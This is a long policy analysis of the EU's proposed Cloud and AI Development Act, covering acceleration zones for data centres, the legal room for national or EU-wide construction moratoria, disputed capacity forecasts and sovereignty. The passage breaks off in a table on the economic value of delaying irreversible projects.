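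Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, recommended an EU law on cloud and AI in his 2024 report on competitiveness. He argued that computing and AI would drive long-term growth, according to *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of 9 April 2025 set the target of tripling data centre capacity and announced a law to achieve it.

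A public consultation between April and July 2025 drew 436 responses. By the end of September, national officials were discussing the planned act. The Council of the EU's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2025), a note for one of their meetings, shows that they expected it to become a central instrument for competitiveness and sovereignty. Sovereignty here means Europe's ability to run its computing without depending on firms subject to foreign law. The Commission's internal scrutiny board approved the impact assessment on 8 May 2026 but asked for improvements. The European Commission published the proposal, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), or CADA, on 3 June.

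The tripling target appears in the proposal's explanatory memorandum but in none of the articles on data centres. It has no starting figure in megawatts and no national quotas, so no government would break the law by failing to triple its capacity. The deadline is also unclear, because the memorandum repeats the phrase "five-to-seven years" 14 months after the Action Plan. Counting from the proposal moves the deadline from 2030–2032 to 2031–2033. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, gives it as 2030. The Commission also aims to reach "the needed capacity by 2035" but gives no figure for that capacity.

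This looseness leaves some room for a pause. The 18 GW that tripling would add works out at about 2.6 GW a year over seven years, or 3.6 GW a year over five. If nothing opened for two years, builders could still meet the seven-year deadline by adding 3.6 GW a year afterwards, the same pace the five-year deadline requires without a pause. Real freezes are milder, because sites with permits usually carry on. A pause with an end date could therefore fit the target in theory, if the industry could build that fast. The coalition's pause is open-ended, so it would fit only if the democratic decision the coalition wants came quickly.

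### AI factories and gigafactories

The Action Plan also covers computing sites that the EU helps to pay for. AI factories are publicly funded supercomputers, with staff who help start-ups and researchers use them. By October 2025 the EU had selected 19. Gigafactories are larger sites for training the most advanced models. The plan provided for up to five, each with around 100,000 advanced AI chips, supported by a €20 billion investment facility. When the Commission asked for expressions of interest in building gigafactories, it received 76 by June 2025, proposing 60 sites in 16 member states.

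The gigafactories would be large sites but a small part of the expansion. An advanced chip and its share of the server need roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, so a site with 100,000 chips would need 150 to 200 MW. Five such sites would have at most 1 GW, about one eighteenth of the capacity that tripling requires. A government could therefore exempt the gigafactories from a moratorium and still stop most of the growth.

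CADA treats the gigafactories as part of a system that still lacks private data centres. It does not choose sites for the gigafactories, but Article 7 would require each member state to adopt a national cloud and AI strategy with measures to invest in AI factories and gigafactories. Article 9 would commit the EU to matching the computing time that countries contribute to selected frontier AI projects, as far as capacity on its supercomputers allows.

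### The duty to designate an acceleration zone

The main measure in CADA's data centre chapter is the acceleration zone, where data centres get faster permits. Article 10 would require a member state to designate at least one within six months of the act entering into force, "where data centre capacity is being deployed" on its territory. The memorandum includes the same limit, but the article's wording matters more because a court would apply it.

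It is unclear when the condition is met. CADA takes its definition of a data centre from the EU's rules on energy statistics, which cover structures of any size that house and run servers. On a literal reading, one small server hall under construction would be enough. The recitals, the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret a law, also mention the "expansion and modernisation" of data centres in the zones, which suggests that new equipment in an old building counts as deployment. If so, practically every member state would need a zone.

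Article 15 supports the same conclusion. It has the Commission identify "underserved areas" that could later become acceleration zones. Few companies are likely to be building in such areas, so it would be odd if a country could avoid the duty because little was happening there.

Governments would have much more freedom over the zone itself. They would have to consider eight aspects, including grid capacity, waste heat reuse, environmental impact, a preference for previously developed land, and the minimum and maximum size of the facilities. Article 10 sets no minimum area or capacity for the zone as a whole, so a government could apparently designate one disused factory site and cap each building there at 20 MW.

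Local planners would only have to consider making room for data centres in the zones. National governments would have to involve regional and local authorities, telecoms operators and grid operators in choosing the zones, but not residents. Article 12 lists informing the public "with the aim of increasing public acceptance of the data centre project" as one possible task for officials. The coalition wants people to decide before anyone builds, whereas under the proposal officials would explain a project that already has a place reserved for it. Existing EU law would still let residents comment when authorities assess the environmental effects of a plan.

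Where appropriate, governments would also have to analyse the zones' energy needs and the resulting emissions at least every three years. Grid companies would have to take these analyses into account in their investment plans. Publishing the analyses would provide some of the figures that Investigate Europe's journalists had to estimate.

### What a project gains inside a zone

| | Inside a zone | Outside a zone |
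|---|---|---|
| Permits | one baseline permit for the zone, plus any specific to the installation | all permits, project by project |
| Time limit | 12 months from a complete application | national rules |
| Environmental assessment | fast-track procedures for strategic projects | ordinary procedures |
| Help for the developer | a single information point | national arrangements |
| Priority | the highest status that national law has | whatever national law provides |

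The baseline permit in Article 13 would be the biggest change. The government would carry out the planning and environmental assessments for the whole zone, then authorise data centres there in general. Later developers would need further permits only for anything the baseline permit did not cover. For example, if the government had approved an old factory site for data centres, a company could still need a permit for its particular generators, but neighbours could no longer expect the authorities to reconsider whether a data centre belonged there.

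Opposition would therefore count most when the zone is designated. That would happen early, possibly before anyone knew which company would build there or how much water its cooling would need.

The 12-month limit is only a deadline for officials to decide, and Article 13 does not grant approval automatically if they miss it. Article 13 also sets no deadline for the baseline permit, so a slow government could designate a zone on time and still leave developers waiting for the permit. The fast-track environmental procedures come from a separate regulation, which was itself still a proposal when the Commission published CADA.

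The plan's largest gap is electricity. According to the recitals, the baseline permit would not cover permits for the grid connection. Governments should make connections in the zones clear and efficient, but the law itself would not build any substations. In a city like Amsterdam, where the shortage of grid capacity could last until 2036, a developer could have every building permit within a year and still have no power. Speculative projects are easier for officials to control. Article 11 would require them to allocate resources in the zones fairly and prevent companies from reserving capacity to keep others out.

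Article 11 would also make governments use the EU's common indicators when they set sustainability requirements for the zones, but it would not oblige them to set demanding requirements. Article 12 would give developers a right to help with building permits, water, wastewater, heat and network connections from a single information point throughout the life of a project. Small companies would get special attention.

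### Strategic projects and the capacity gap

Under Article 14, the Commission could also name individual data centres as strategic projects after an open call. A project would need to meet at least two of five criteria:

- it supports essential public services such as health care, research or security;
- it has highly sustainable or innovative features;
- it helps to stabilise the electricity grid, for instance by adding clean power and storage;
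- it uses chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU;
- it relieves a major shortage of computing capacity and contributes significantly to the local economy.

A project could qualify as strategic by using European chips to serve hospitals, without any unusual environmental merit. The designation would last for the project's predicted lifetime, though the Commission could withdraw it if the project stopped meeting the criteria. Strategic projects should get support from EU funds, and governments could subsidise them within the EU's state aid rules. The article does not confine them to acceleration zones. The designation would not replace a building permit, so a town could still refuse a strategic project.

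Finally, the Commission would monitor how much computing capacity the EU has, how much customers want and how large the gap is. It could recommend measures to a country that lagged behind, but the chapter gives it no power to order a country to build more.

### What the treaties leave to governments

The Commission bases CADA on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The rules on capacity rest on Article 114, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of the single market. The Commission argues that countries differ too much in how they expand capacity, set sustainability requirements and grant permits. Article 173, on industrial competitiveness, supports the programmes and national strategies, but does not allow the EU to harmonise national law.

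A government might object that Article 114 is the wrong basis for a law about permits and land, but the objection would probably fail. Article 192 requires every government to agree to EU environmental measures that affect land use or the quantity of water available, or that significantly affect a country's choice of energy sources. Article 194, on energy policy, also protects that choice and the general structure of a country's energy supply. But CADA leaves governments to choose the site, the size of the buildings and the sources of power, and the EU has already used Article 114 for permit deadlines in its 2024 law on factories for clean technology.

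These articles also protect less than campaigners might hope. A government that refuses to supply data centres with gas can invoke its right to choose its energy sources, but it would find it harder to use that right to justify refusing one kind of customer.

Lawyers commenting on CADA have focused on issues other than a freeze. The Irish firm William Fry calls the sovereignty rules the most politically significant part, and Arthur Cox suggests that developers prepare credible plans for reusing waste heat. The answers below are therefore inferences from the proposal, the treaties and earlier court cases, rather than published legal opinions.

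### A town that refuses permits

National planning law determines whether a town outside any acceleration zone can stop issuing permits for large data centres for a year. Dutch councils, for example, can use a preparatory decision, as Haarlemmermeer did in 2019. CADA would change very little for such a town, since its permit rules apply only inside the zones.

The town would still have to respect the EU's Services Directive. In 2018 the EU Court of Justice applied the directive to a zoning plan in the Dutch town of Appingedam that kept clothes and shoe shops out of a retail park. The court accepted that a town may restrict where businesses open to protect its centre, but the rule must not discriminate by nationality, must serve a public interest, and must go no further than necessary. A one-year pause while the town writes a policy for an overloaded grid should have a good chance of meeting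 these conditions, but a pause on American companies alone would not, because it would discriminate by nationality.

The town would also have to be careful with its reasons, because the directive forbids authorities to make a permit depend on proof of economic need or market demand, although planning rules with non-economic aims are exempt. A full substation is therefore a much safer reason than a claim that Europe has enough data centres. This is awkward for the campaign, because need is central to its case. Politicians can still debate need when they write the policy, but a council that asked each applicant to prove demand would risk a lawsuit.

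Inside a zone, the town would have far less room to impose a freeze. The national government would designate the area and would only have to involve the town. Once the baseline permit existed, a local freeze would contradict it and the EU regulation would take precedence, so a town that objects would have to fight the designation itself.

A country could combine the two approaches by allowing large sites in its zones and refusing them everywhere else. The two locations that the Netherlands reserves for hyperscale sites already resemble acceleration zones, though they lack the faster permits. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms companies, supports the zones but fears a "two-speed deployment framework" and wants to extend the simpler procedures to projects elsewhere. If Parliament and the Council agreed, towns outside the zones would lose much of the freedom that the Commission's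 text leaves them.

### A country that designates no zone or halts all large projects

Until CADA enters into force, no EU rule requires a country to designate acceleration zones. A national government can pause large projects if its own law allows it and the pause meets the same conditions on discrimination, necessity and proportionality that apply to a town's pause. The Dutch halt of 2022, which had a nine-month limit and a clear threshold, is the obvious model. If CADA entered into force in mid-2027, the duty to designate zones would apply from about the end of that year. A one-year national freeze that began in January 2027 would be over by then.

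Afterwards, a country with data centres under construction and no zone would be in breach. The Commission could take it to the Court of Justice, which could impose fines if the country ignored a first judgment. This usually takes years. Meanwhile, developers would have no zone in which to claim the faster permits, so a government willing to accept a long legal fight could delay that part of the act considerably.

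A country that halted construction altogether could argue that the duty no longer applied because nobody was deploying capacity on its territory. The argument would be weak if work continued on half-built sites or operators kept adding servers to existing buildings, and earlier pauses allowed both. A judge might also reject it because it would give the fewest obligations to the countries that did most to obstruct data centres, which would defeat the purpose of the law.

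Even if the argument succeeded, Article 7 would still require every member state to adopt a strategy within a year, with "measures to support the deployment of data centre capacity". It contains no exception for countries where nobody is building. The strategy should focus on "high-value" data centres with high environmental standards, so a country could refuse many projects but hardly all of them. However, the Commission might struggle to use Article 7 against a national planning law, because the treaty article on which it is based excludes harmonisation of national laws.

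A partial halt would be easier to defend. A government could stop every large project except those in one zone. It could also stop everything over 70 MW and designate a zone for smaller buildings, relying on the maximum size that it must consider under Article 10. The Commission might call a very small zone a sham, but the text contains no figure to support that objection, and a zone that actually offered quick permits for 20 MW buildings would be hard to dismiss.

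A halt on grid connections, like the one around Dublin from 2021, would also be more likely to survive than a halt on permits. The EU's electricity directive lets network companies refuse access when they lack capacity, provided they give substantiated reasons, and CADA doesn't change that rule. But the shortage has to be real. If a grid had spare capacity and its operator refused only AI data centres because the government disapproved of AI, the refusal would be much more vulnerable in court.

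As a last resort, a country could turn to Article 114, which lets it keep a stricter national rule to protect the environment after the EU has harmonised a field. The country must notify the Commission and justify the rule. If it introduces the rule after harmonisation, it must also present new scientific evidence and show that the problem is specific to its own territory. A country would therefore be in a somewhat better position if its restriction was already law when CADA passed.

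### An EU-wide pause

No EU institution grants building permits, so the EU could impose a pause only by passing a law. The Commission, which wants to triple data centre capacity, would normally have to propose that law. Parliament can ask for a proposal but can't pass a law alone.

The voting rules depend on the reason for the pause. If the aim was to protect the climate, land or water supplies, Article 192 would probably apply, and any one of the 27 governments, many of which have building programmes of their own, could veto it. A pause under Article 114 would need only a qualified majority in the Council, at least 55% of member states with 65% of the population. In a 2004 case on oral tobacco, the Court of Justice accepted that the EU can use this article to ban a product, even provisionally. Supporters could argue that a common pause was better for the single market than 27 different ones.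 That would be a bold argument, because the court has also held that the EU has no general power to regulate the market, and stopping construction everywhere does not obviously make trade easier.

Article 122 also gives the Council an emergency power to respond to severe difficulties in energy supply. It can act by qualified majority on a Commission proposal, without a vote in Parliament. Governments used this power in 2022 to cut electricity demand after Russia reduced its gas deliveries. In a similar shortage, they might be able to stop new data centres from connecting to the grid for a few months, but they could hardly use it for a pause that lasted until society had decided what AI is for.

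The EU could more easily pause its own support. Article 14 says that the Commission "may" designate strategic projects, so the Commission could choose not to open a call. The EU could also withhold money for gigafactories. Parliament or the Council could delay CADA, as Beyond Fossil Fuels wants, or reject it. This would stop the EU from accelerating construction, but building would continue because developers would keep applying under national rules.

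A series of national halts is a more realistic route to a continent-wide one. The coalition allows for this by addressing its demand to local, national and European leaders. Governments could agree on a common size threshold and end date without an EU law, but countries that stayed out would be well placed to attract the projects the others had stopped.

### Where the proposal stands

CADA was still some way from becoming law in December 2026. The European Parliament's official summary of the proposal, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, explains that Parliament and the Council decide on it as equals under the ordinary legislative procedure. Both were still working on their amendments.

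The two members of the European Parliament in charge of the file have written a draft report. Cattan (2026), who supports their changes, writes in the opinion piece *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'* that they want "participation before designation", benefits for the communities that host data centres, and more openness about environmental effects. They also want countries, in their national strategies, to weigh the Commission's "AI first" principle against verified grid capacity, expected power demand, local water supplies and climate plans. The rest of Parliament may not follow them.

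The changes would not introduce a moratorium, but they would require a government to consult residents before it designated a zone, when opponents could still stop the designation. A duty to check grid capacity and water could also give a country a lawful reason, under CADA itself, to plan for fewer or smaller data centres.

CENTR's *EU policy update June 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the association of national internet domain registries, listed the act among the files that Ireland intended to advance during its Council presidency from July to December. Under the Irish presidency, the Council produced two sets of amendments, which were not yet public when Cattan wrote in December. He suspects that they go in a different direction from the draft report. Lithuania takes over the presidency in January 2027. Meanwhile, the European Committee of the Regions, which speaks for local and regional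 authorities, has appointed the Dutch politician René Jansen to draft its opinion, according to its *Stakeholder consultation on Cloud and AI Development Act*. The opinion is only advisory, but the committee's members include the kind of local politicians whose areas would host the zones.

The data centre industry broadly likes the chapter on construction. The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA, 2026) said that pre-qualified zones would remove one of the main barriers to building. It also welcomed the single information points and strategic project status. It wants clearer time limits for each phase of permitting, access to subsidies, more investment in the grid, and non-drinking water for cooling. The association accepts that procedures should "respect local communities" but does not ask for residents to have a right to refuse.

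CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, attacked the proposal on the day it appeared. Its response, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), objects that the act discriminates, a complaint that EPRS attributes mainly to non-European companies worried about losing access to the cloud market. CCIA's October position paper, *Making the Cloud and AI Development Act work*, is subtitled "Expanding capacity, preserving choice", so the group's opposition to the act has nothing to do with a moratorium. Other critics find the same sovereignty rules too weak. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report by Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) for the think tank Open Future, concludes that the rules are more likely to preserve the status quo than to help European providers grow.

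The dispute over cloud providers has drawn attention away from the acceleration zones. Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) covered Parliament's aims four days after the November protests, and its headline and summary were about control over technology and help for European industry. An earlier Euronews article, *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act gets mixed reception* (2026), included the view that tripling capacity would be impossible without "intrusive market engineering".

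Campaigners have tried to bring data centres themselves back into the debate. In early December, People vs Big Tech, a network of groups critical of large tech companies, published a YouGov poll from six EU countries and Britain. Cattan reports that between 74% and 87% of people in each country wanted local communities to have a vote on whether to build data centres, and between 69% and 91% wanted strict environmental limits. A campaign group commissioned the poll, and people often favour having a say when a pollster offers them one, but the wording alone can't easily explain majorities that large. Under the Commission's text, a government could hold such a vote before it designated a zone. Once it had issued the baseline permit, a local vote against data centres there would probably have no legal force.

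## The claim that Europe needs the capacity

The coalition wants construction to wait until people have decided what data centres are for, but the European Commission argues that the EU must quickly build more capacity at home. It says that demand for computing is growing and that Europe has too little capacity to meet it, so European firms have to depend on foreign suppliers or move abroad. In the memorandum that introduces CADA, it writes that the shortage "forces European enterprises to route critical workloads through foreign hyperscaler infrastructure". The industry's association, EUDCA, likewise said in June that Europe's ability to compete in AI will depend on data centres.

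The evidence that demand is growing is good, but the evidence for each later step is thinner.

### The forecasts behind the target

The forecasts come from a study by six organisations, including the consultancies Technopolis and Wavestone. The European Commission used the study to estimate existing capacity and future demand, and gives the main results in its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), published with CADA. The consultants counted the commercial sites in an online directory, then added others from a survey and any hyperscale sites they knew of. This gave a capacity of 12.4 GW for the EU in 2025, excluding server halls that private companies run for their own use. They estimated that demand was almost 3 GW higher.

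Without a new law, they expect capacity to grow by 12% a year and reach about 42 GW in 2036. Demand would grow by 13% a year, so the gap would widen to 19 GW. The gap would be 12 GW in their low-growth scenario and 23 GW in the high-growth one. The scenarios differ in natural resources, what drives demand, technical progress and how fast the market responds.

The gap is the difference between two large, fast-growing numbers, so a small error in either growth rate changes it a lot. If demand grew by 10% a year instead of 13%, it would reach about 44 GW in 2036 and the gap would almost disappear. At 15%, the gap would be about 30 GW. Few people could forecast growth in AI use eleven years ahead to within two or three percentage points a year.

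Even on these forecasts, tripling capacity in five years looks excessive. The impact assessment aims to triple capacity by 2030, which would mean about 37 GW. If demand grew by 13% a year, it would be only about 28 GW by then. It would reach 37 GW in about 2032, seven years after the Commission announced the target, so the Commission's figures support a seven-year timetable much better.

Other forecasters expect faster growth. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2024 that European demand would more than triple by 2030, according to *Special Compute Zones*, a paper in which the think tank Centre for Future Generations argues for faster construction. At the Commission's rate, demand would less than double between 2025 and 2030.

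The share of EU enterprises that buy cloud services rose from 18% in 2014 to 53% in 2025. Only 13.5% use AI. The European Commission attributes this partly to cost and a lack of infrastructure. But many firms may not have found a use for AI yet, in which case new data centres would do little to raise the share that use it.

### What the impact assessment covers

Beyond Fossil Fuels doubts the projections and wants robust, independent modelling. The consultants worked for the Commission, and the sensitivity of their result to the growth rate supports the group's doubts. But the group also claims that "no comprehensive impact assessment" has examined the economic consequences of the expansion or who will bear the costs. The Commission had published a long impact assessment six months earlier, so the claim holds only if that assessment does not count as comprehensive.

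The assessment does put numbers on several effects of faster permits and national support for data centres, the package that the Commission preferred for expanding capacity:

- data centre operators would gain €8 billion to €27 billion over ten years, mainly by opening sites sooner;
- national authorities would spend €106 million to €236 million;
- data centres would use 408 TWh of electricity in 2036, instead of 314 TWh without the package;
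- cumulative emissions up to 2036 would be 82 million tonnes higher.

It also estimates that EU data centres consumed 76 billion litres of water in 2025, or 0.04% of the fresh water that Europeans take from rivers, lakes and the ground.

The largest omission is the effect on household electricity bills. The Commission reported what operators would gain but left out consumer prices because estimating them "would require too many unverifiable assumptions". It also concluded that the overall macroeconomic impact of building data centres is "best analysed qualitatively". It expects the main economic benefit to come from more productive businesses, but gives no total for that benefit. Its summary table of costs and benefits excludes social and environmental effects that have no market price.

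Beyond Fossil Fuels is wrong to claim that nobody has assessed the economics, but it is right that the Commission has not worked out who pays. The group's own estimate of €73.45 billion does not show who pays either.

The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, in *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), rejected the first two versions of the assessment before its approval in May. It called the first version's ratios of benefits to costs "not plausible". It found that the second version appeared to overestimate the benefits and that some assumptions, which the drafters admitted were arbitrary, seemed to drive the results. A second rejection is normally final, but the Commission submitted a third version on 30 April.

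Most of the board's objections were about the rules for sovereign cloud services. The board did not challenge the forecast of data centre demand in any of its three opinions, so its criticism is a reason to be cautious about the document as a whole, but not evidence that there is no capacity gap.

### How far behind Europe is

BloombergNEF estimates EU capacity at about 9 GW, more than a quarter below the European Commission's figure of 12.4 GW. The two estimates probably cover different sites. Estimates of EU capacity relative to that of the United States differ even more. Turki combines BloombergNEF's figure with one from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield and finds that the EU has less than a quarter of American capacity. The Commission gives the EU 20% of world capacity and the US 42%, which would give the EU almost half of American capacity.

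Europe is much further behind in AI computing. The Centre for Future Generations cites research by Epoch AI that puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 5% and the US's at nearly 75%. Those shares come from a sample that covered roughly a fifth of the world total in March 2025. They are old for such a fast-moving industry, but the difference is far too large to be a sampling error.

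American data centres also serve customers in other countries, so Europe's small share of the world's computers does not necessarily mean it has a shortage. Nikolas Becker of the German Informatics Society told Turki that he was glad Europe "did not needlessly sink capital into early mistakes". By the same sources' figures, the target of tripling EU capacity from 9 GW would leave it below the current US level, which is far too low if the aim is to match the US.

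Prices and vacancies are better evidence of a shortage. According to the European Commission, 7.4% of the space in Europe's main data centre markets is vacant, a record low. Asking prices for a small colocation lease of 100 kW have risen by 51% since 2022. Customers in Europe were also expected to take up another 854 MW in 2025, which would make it the third year in a row in which they took up more capacity than the industry added.

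These figures show that space to rent is hard to find in Frankfurt and Amsterdam, but not that the EU as a whole is short of 3 GW. Nobody can observe how much computing customers would have bought if there had been more space, so the consultants had to estimate it. Large cloud companies also cause part of the scarcity by leasing space before it is ready. The Commission adds that some of them buy land and reserve electricity without building anything.

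### Power reserved, power drawn and servers at work

Max Schulze's claim that Germany uses only 35% of its capacity and the Netherlands about 30% points the other way. It is hard to see how a market with 7.4% vacancy could be two thirds empty. But both figures can be right, because "used" has several meanings. The 100 MW example site might look like this:

| What is measured | Illustrative amount |
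|---|---|
| Power reserved from the grid | 130 MW |
| Computing capacity that tenants have leased | 93 MW |
| Power the computers draw on average | 45 MW |
| Share of time the processors are doing useful work | 25% |

Almost all of this site is let, but its computers and cooling draw less than half of the reserved power, and most of its processors are idle. Idle servers still draw a good deal of power, so the share of reserved power in use is normally higher than the share of computing capacity doing useful work.

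Schulze did not say which of these he meant. His figures would be normal for processor time. They would be low but possible for power drawn, particularly at new sites that are still filling up. They cannot describe leased space in the main markets.

The Commission's energy forecast implies a higher figure for power drawn. The 46 GW of private and public capacity in its model would have to run at about 63% on average to reach 314 TWh in 2036. The forecast assumes that rate, and Schmidt and Joyner's estimate of 77 TWh for existing European sites suggests that actual use may be lower. If all of that electricity went to the Commission's 12.4 GW, it would run at about 55% on average, and their total includes countries outside the EU. Individual countries could be well below that, but 35% is not a safe figure for Europe as a whole.

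Schulze's point still has some merit. If the EU's 9 GW did run at 35% on average, raising that to 50% would provide as much extra computing as building 3.9 GW of similar data centres. That is about a fifth of what tripling requires, and more than the Commission's estimate of the current shortage. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026), public bodies support sharing cloud resources because it would make better use of idle ones.

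But operators can't use all the spare capacity. A bank needs enough servers for its busiest hour and a second set in case the first fails. Unused space in a leased hall belongs to a tenant who may be planning to fill it. And a hall designed for traditional servers cannot take AI racks without new cooling and wiring. Better use of existing sites could replace some construction, especially for ordinary cloud services, but probably little of the construction meant for AI.

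### Would firms leave?

The European Commission warns that a shortage may lead European businesses to move overseas, but its evidence is thin. It cites a warning from the French AI company Mistral that a lack of data centres could become a roadblock for AI in Europe. Mistral knows the market well, but it also benefits from cheaper computing. And a company that can't find servers in France can stay there and rent them in another country.

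Distance does matter for some uses. A signal takes 10 to 15 milliseconds to travel from Poland to Frankfurt and back, compared with less than 5 between many western European cities. The Commission says this puts a financial technology firm in Warsaw at a disadvantage. The Centre for Future Generations gives the example of a factory where AI inspects products on a fast-moving line and a short delay lets faulty ones through.

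These arguments support building data centres near the people and machines that use them, and many of those data centres could be small. The arguments are much weaker for a very large site that trains AI models, because training takes weeks and a delay of a few milliseconds makes no difference. A chatbot user wouldn't notice a delay of 15 milliseconds either. A moratorium that covered only large sites would still allow most of the data centres that need to be near their users.

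Electricity prices, which faster permits would not change, give companies a stronger reason to train their models elsewhere. The Commission puts the industrial price at 19 cents per kWh in the EU and 9 cents in the US. At those prices, the 100 MW example site would pay about €150 million a year in the EU and €72 million in the US. The real difference is probably smaller, since the European figure is for customers that use less than 2,000 MWh a year and the example site uses about 800,000. Prices are also much lower in Finland (10 cents) and Sweden (12 cents) than in Germany (27.5 cents).

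### Who would own the new buildings?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold over 70% of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have about 2% each.

This dependence carries risks. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data in criminal cases from companies under US jurisdiction, even if the servers are in Europe. A Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach the American authorities. The Commission also cites the case of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, who lost access to a service after the US imposed sanctions on him. A data centre in Europe would not have helped in either case, because American law applied to the company providing the service.

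Building more data centres would therefore not reduce the dependence by itself, and the European Commission's forecast supports this. Without a new law, the Commission expects EU capacity to more than triple by 2036 while EU providers' market share stays at around 15%. In scoring its policy options, it gave all three packages for building data centres "no relevance" for reducing reliance on non-EU providers. It expects CADA's rules on sovereign services and public procurement to reduce that reliance instead.

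Construction could even strengthen the American companies. The Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of European data centre demand by 2028. If they took that share of the 18 GW that tripling capacity would add, they would gain almost 12 GW, more than the whole EU has now by BloombergNEF's estimate. European rivals can hardly keep up. OVHcloud, a French provider, invested €361 million in its 2025 financial year, while Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in one quarter.

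Supporters of expansion reasonably reply that scarcity hurts small providers most. Large companies reserve the best data centre space years ahead, and European providers get what is left on worse terms. More space would ease that, and European providers can't grow without servers. But expansion would help them only if they get some of the new space, and CADA's acceleration zones are open to everyone.

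Customers also choose the American companies for reasons unrelated to buildings. Amazon offers about 200 cloud services, while OVHcloud offers about 80. Switching is expensive, and staff have often trained on one company's software. The Commission describes all of this in detail, so it is odd that in the memorandum it blames a lack of data centres.

The capacity needed for sovereignty alone also looks small. The Commission estimates that the public sector accounts for 14% of cloud demand and that a tenth of that needs the two strictest levels of protection, which it expects only EU-controlled providers to supply. That is 1.4% of the market, or about 0.5 GW of the 37 GW that would exist after tripling, if capacity is proportional to revenue. The Commission also wants EU providers to have 30% of the market by 2035. In a market of today's size, doubling their share to reach that goal would take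 less than 2 GW. A government could exempt that much from a moratorium and still stop most of the planned growth.

New data centres would also create a new dependence, because the most advanced AI chips come from outside the EU. The Commission estimates that the computing hardware would cost €3 billion to €4 billion per GW, or €54 billion to €72 billion for 18 GW. That estimate is probably too low for AI sites, since the Commission also says AI infrastructure can cost ten to thirty times as much as an ordinary data centre.

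Becker thinks Europe needs some data centres for its sovereignty, but should start by deciding what it wants to use AI for. This view fits this evidence better than either the tripling target or Schulze's opposition to building more. A secure cloud for hospitals, a small site near a car factory and a 1 GW campus for training models need different buildings in different places, and a single target in gigawatts does not distinguish between them.

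An investor might object that nobody can list the uses of a new technology in advance, and that private companies will lose their own money if they guess wrong. That is a fair point about the buildings and the chips, but it is less convincing about the grid, because other customers may have to pay for cables that turn out to be unnecessary.

### What a freeze would cost the target

A two-year moratorium would make the tripling target harder to meet, but how much harder depends on the starting capacity and the deadline. The table shows how many gigawatts would have to open each year to meet the target, assuming the target period starts when the moratorium does. The figures for a two-year moratorium cover only the years after it ends.

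| Starting capacity | To be added | Seven years, no stop | Seven years, two-year stop | Five years, no stop | Five years, two-year stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 GW (BloombergNEF) | 18 GW | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 12.4 GW (Commission) | 24.8 GW | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.3 |

At the Commission's growth rate of 12%, the EU now adds about 1.5 GW a year. Even without a freeze, builders would have to more than double that pace to triple capacity in seven years. If nothing opened for two years and the five-year deadline did not move, they would then have to build more than five times as fast as now, which is not realistic.

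The Commission may well miss the faster deadline even without a freeze. It expects its preferred package to bring capacity to about 60 GW in 2036. If capacity grew at a steady rate until then, it would triple by about 2033, but the tripling would probably come later because the measures would take a few years to have an effect. A freeze would delay it further.

A moratorium's effect on the shortage matters more than its effect on the target. If no new capacity opened in 2027 and 2028 and demand grew as the Commission expects, the shortage at the end of 2028 would be about 8 GW instead of 5 GW. Rents would rise further, and more work would go to servers abroad. Large companies with space already contracted would suffer least. The halt on connections around Dublin reportedly held up €8 billion to €10 billion of planned investment, though some of it may have gone elsewhere in Europe or may still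 go ahead.

A pause that applied only to new permits would take effect later, because sites already under way would still open. The Commission assumes that an average project takes 32 months, including 18 months for permits, which leaves 14 months for construction. Openings would therefore continue for about 14 months, then stop for two years. Starting from 9 GW with seven years to go, builders would add about 3 GW before the gap and then need to add 3.9 GW a year. They would need to add less each year after an immediate stop, because they would have more time left to catch up. But developers could prepare during the pause, and officials could process applications so that permits were ready when it ended.

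Such a pause might cause little delay in the established hubs. A grid connection takes seven to ten years in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris or Dublin, according to the European Commission. A developer that kept its place in the queue could lose two years on the permit and still finish before the power arrived. Developers would have less slack in Italy or Spain, where a connection takes three to five years. The delay would be greatest at old industrial sites that already have a connection, such as the closed coal power stations that the Centre for Future Generations recommends for new data centres. Some have connections of 500 to 1,000 MW, so a government that exempted a handful could keep several gigawatts of the expansion on schedule.

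## Whether to pause first or set conditions

A government could accept all the coalition's claims about emissions, bills and water and still let construction continue under stricter rules. Campaigners therefore need a separate argument for pausing first. They say that the public lacks the facts to judge the projects, that officials decide too fast, and that nobody can undo a data centre once it is built.

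### Haste and irreversibility

The complaint about haste has some basis. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a law to speed up environmental assessments of major building projects, including many of the biggest data centres. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that the law would cap public consultation at 90 days. Microsoft had asked an EU official for capped deadlines at a meeting in late October. Ninety days is three times what residents of North Ockenden had for their 2,700 pages, so the cap is not harsh in itself, but it would apply however complicated the project was. Ioannis Agapakis, a lawyer at the environmental group ClientEarth, warned that shorter consultations could let projects with legal flaws through.

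Some kinds of damage are harder to reverse than others. WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026), a campaign page, accuses Google of felling 250,000 trees in Finland to make space for data centres. A forest like that would take decades to regrow. Grid cables and gas plants also last for decades, and somebody has to pay for them even if the data centre closes. Water use and noise are easier to correct, because an operator can replace the cooling system.

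Economists commonly argue that waiting has value in itself when a decision is hard to reverse and better information is on its way. As a hypothetical example, suppose a data centre is equally likely to be worth €100 million to a region or to cost it €80 million, and that waiting two years would reduce either amount by 15%.

| Decision | If the project is good | If it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
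| Approve now | +€100 million | –€80 million | +€10 million |
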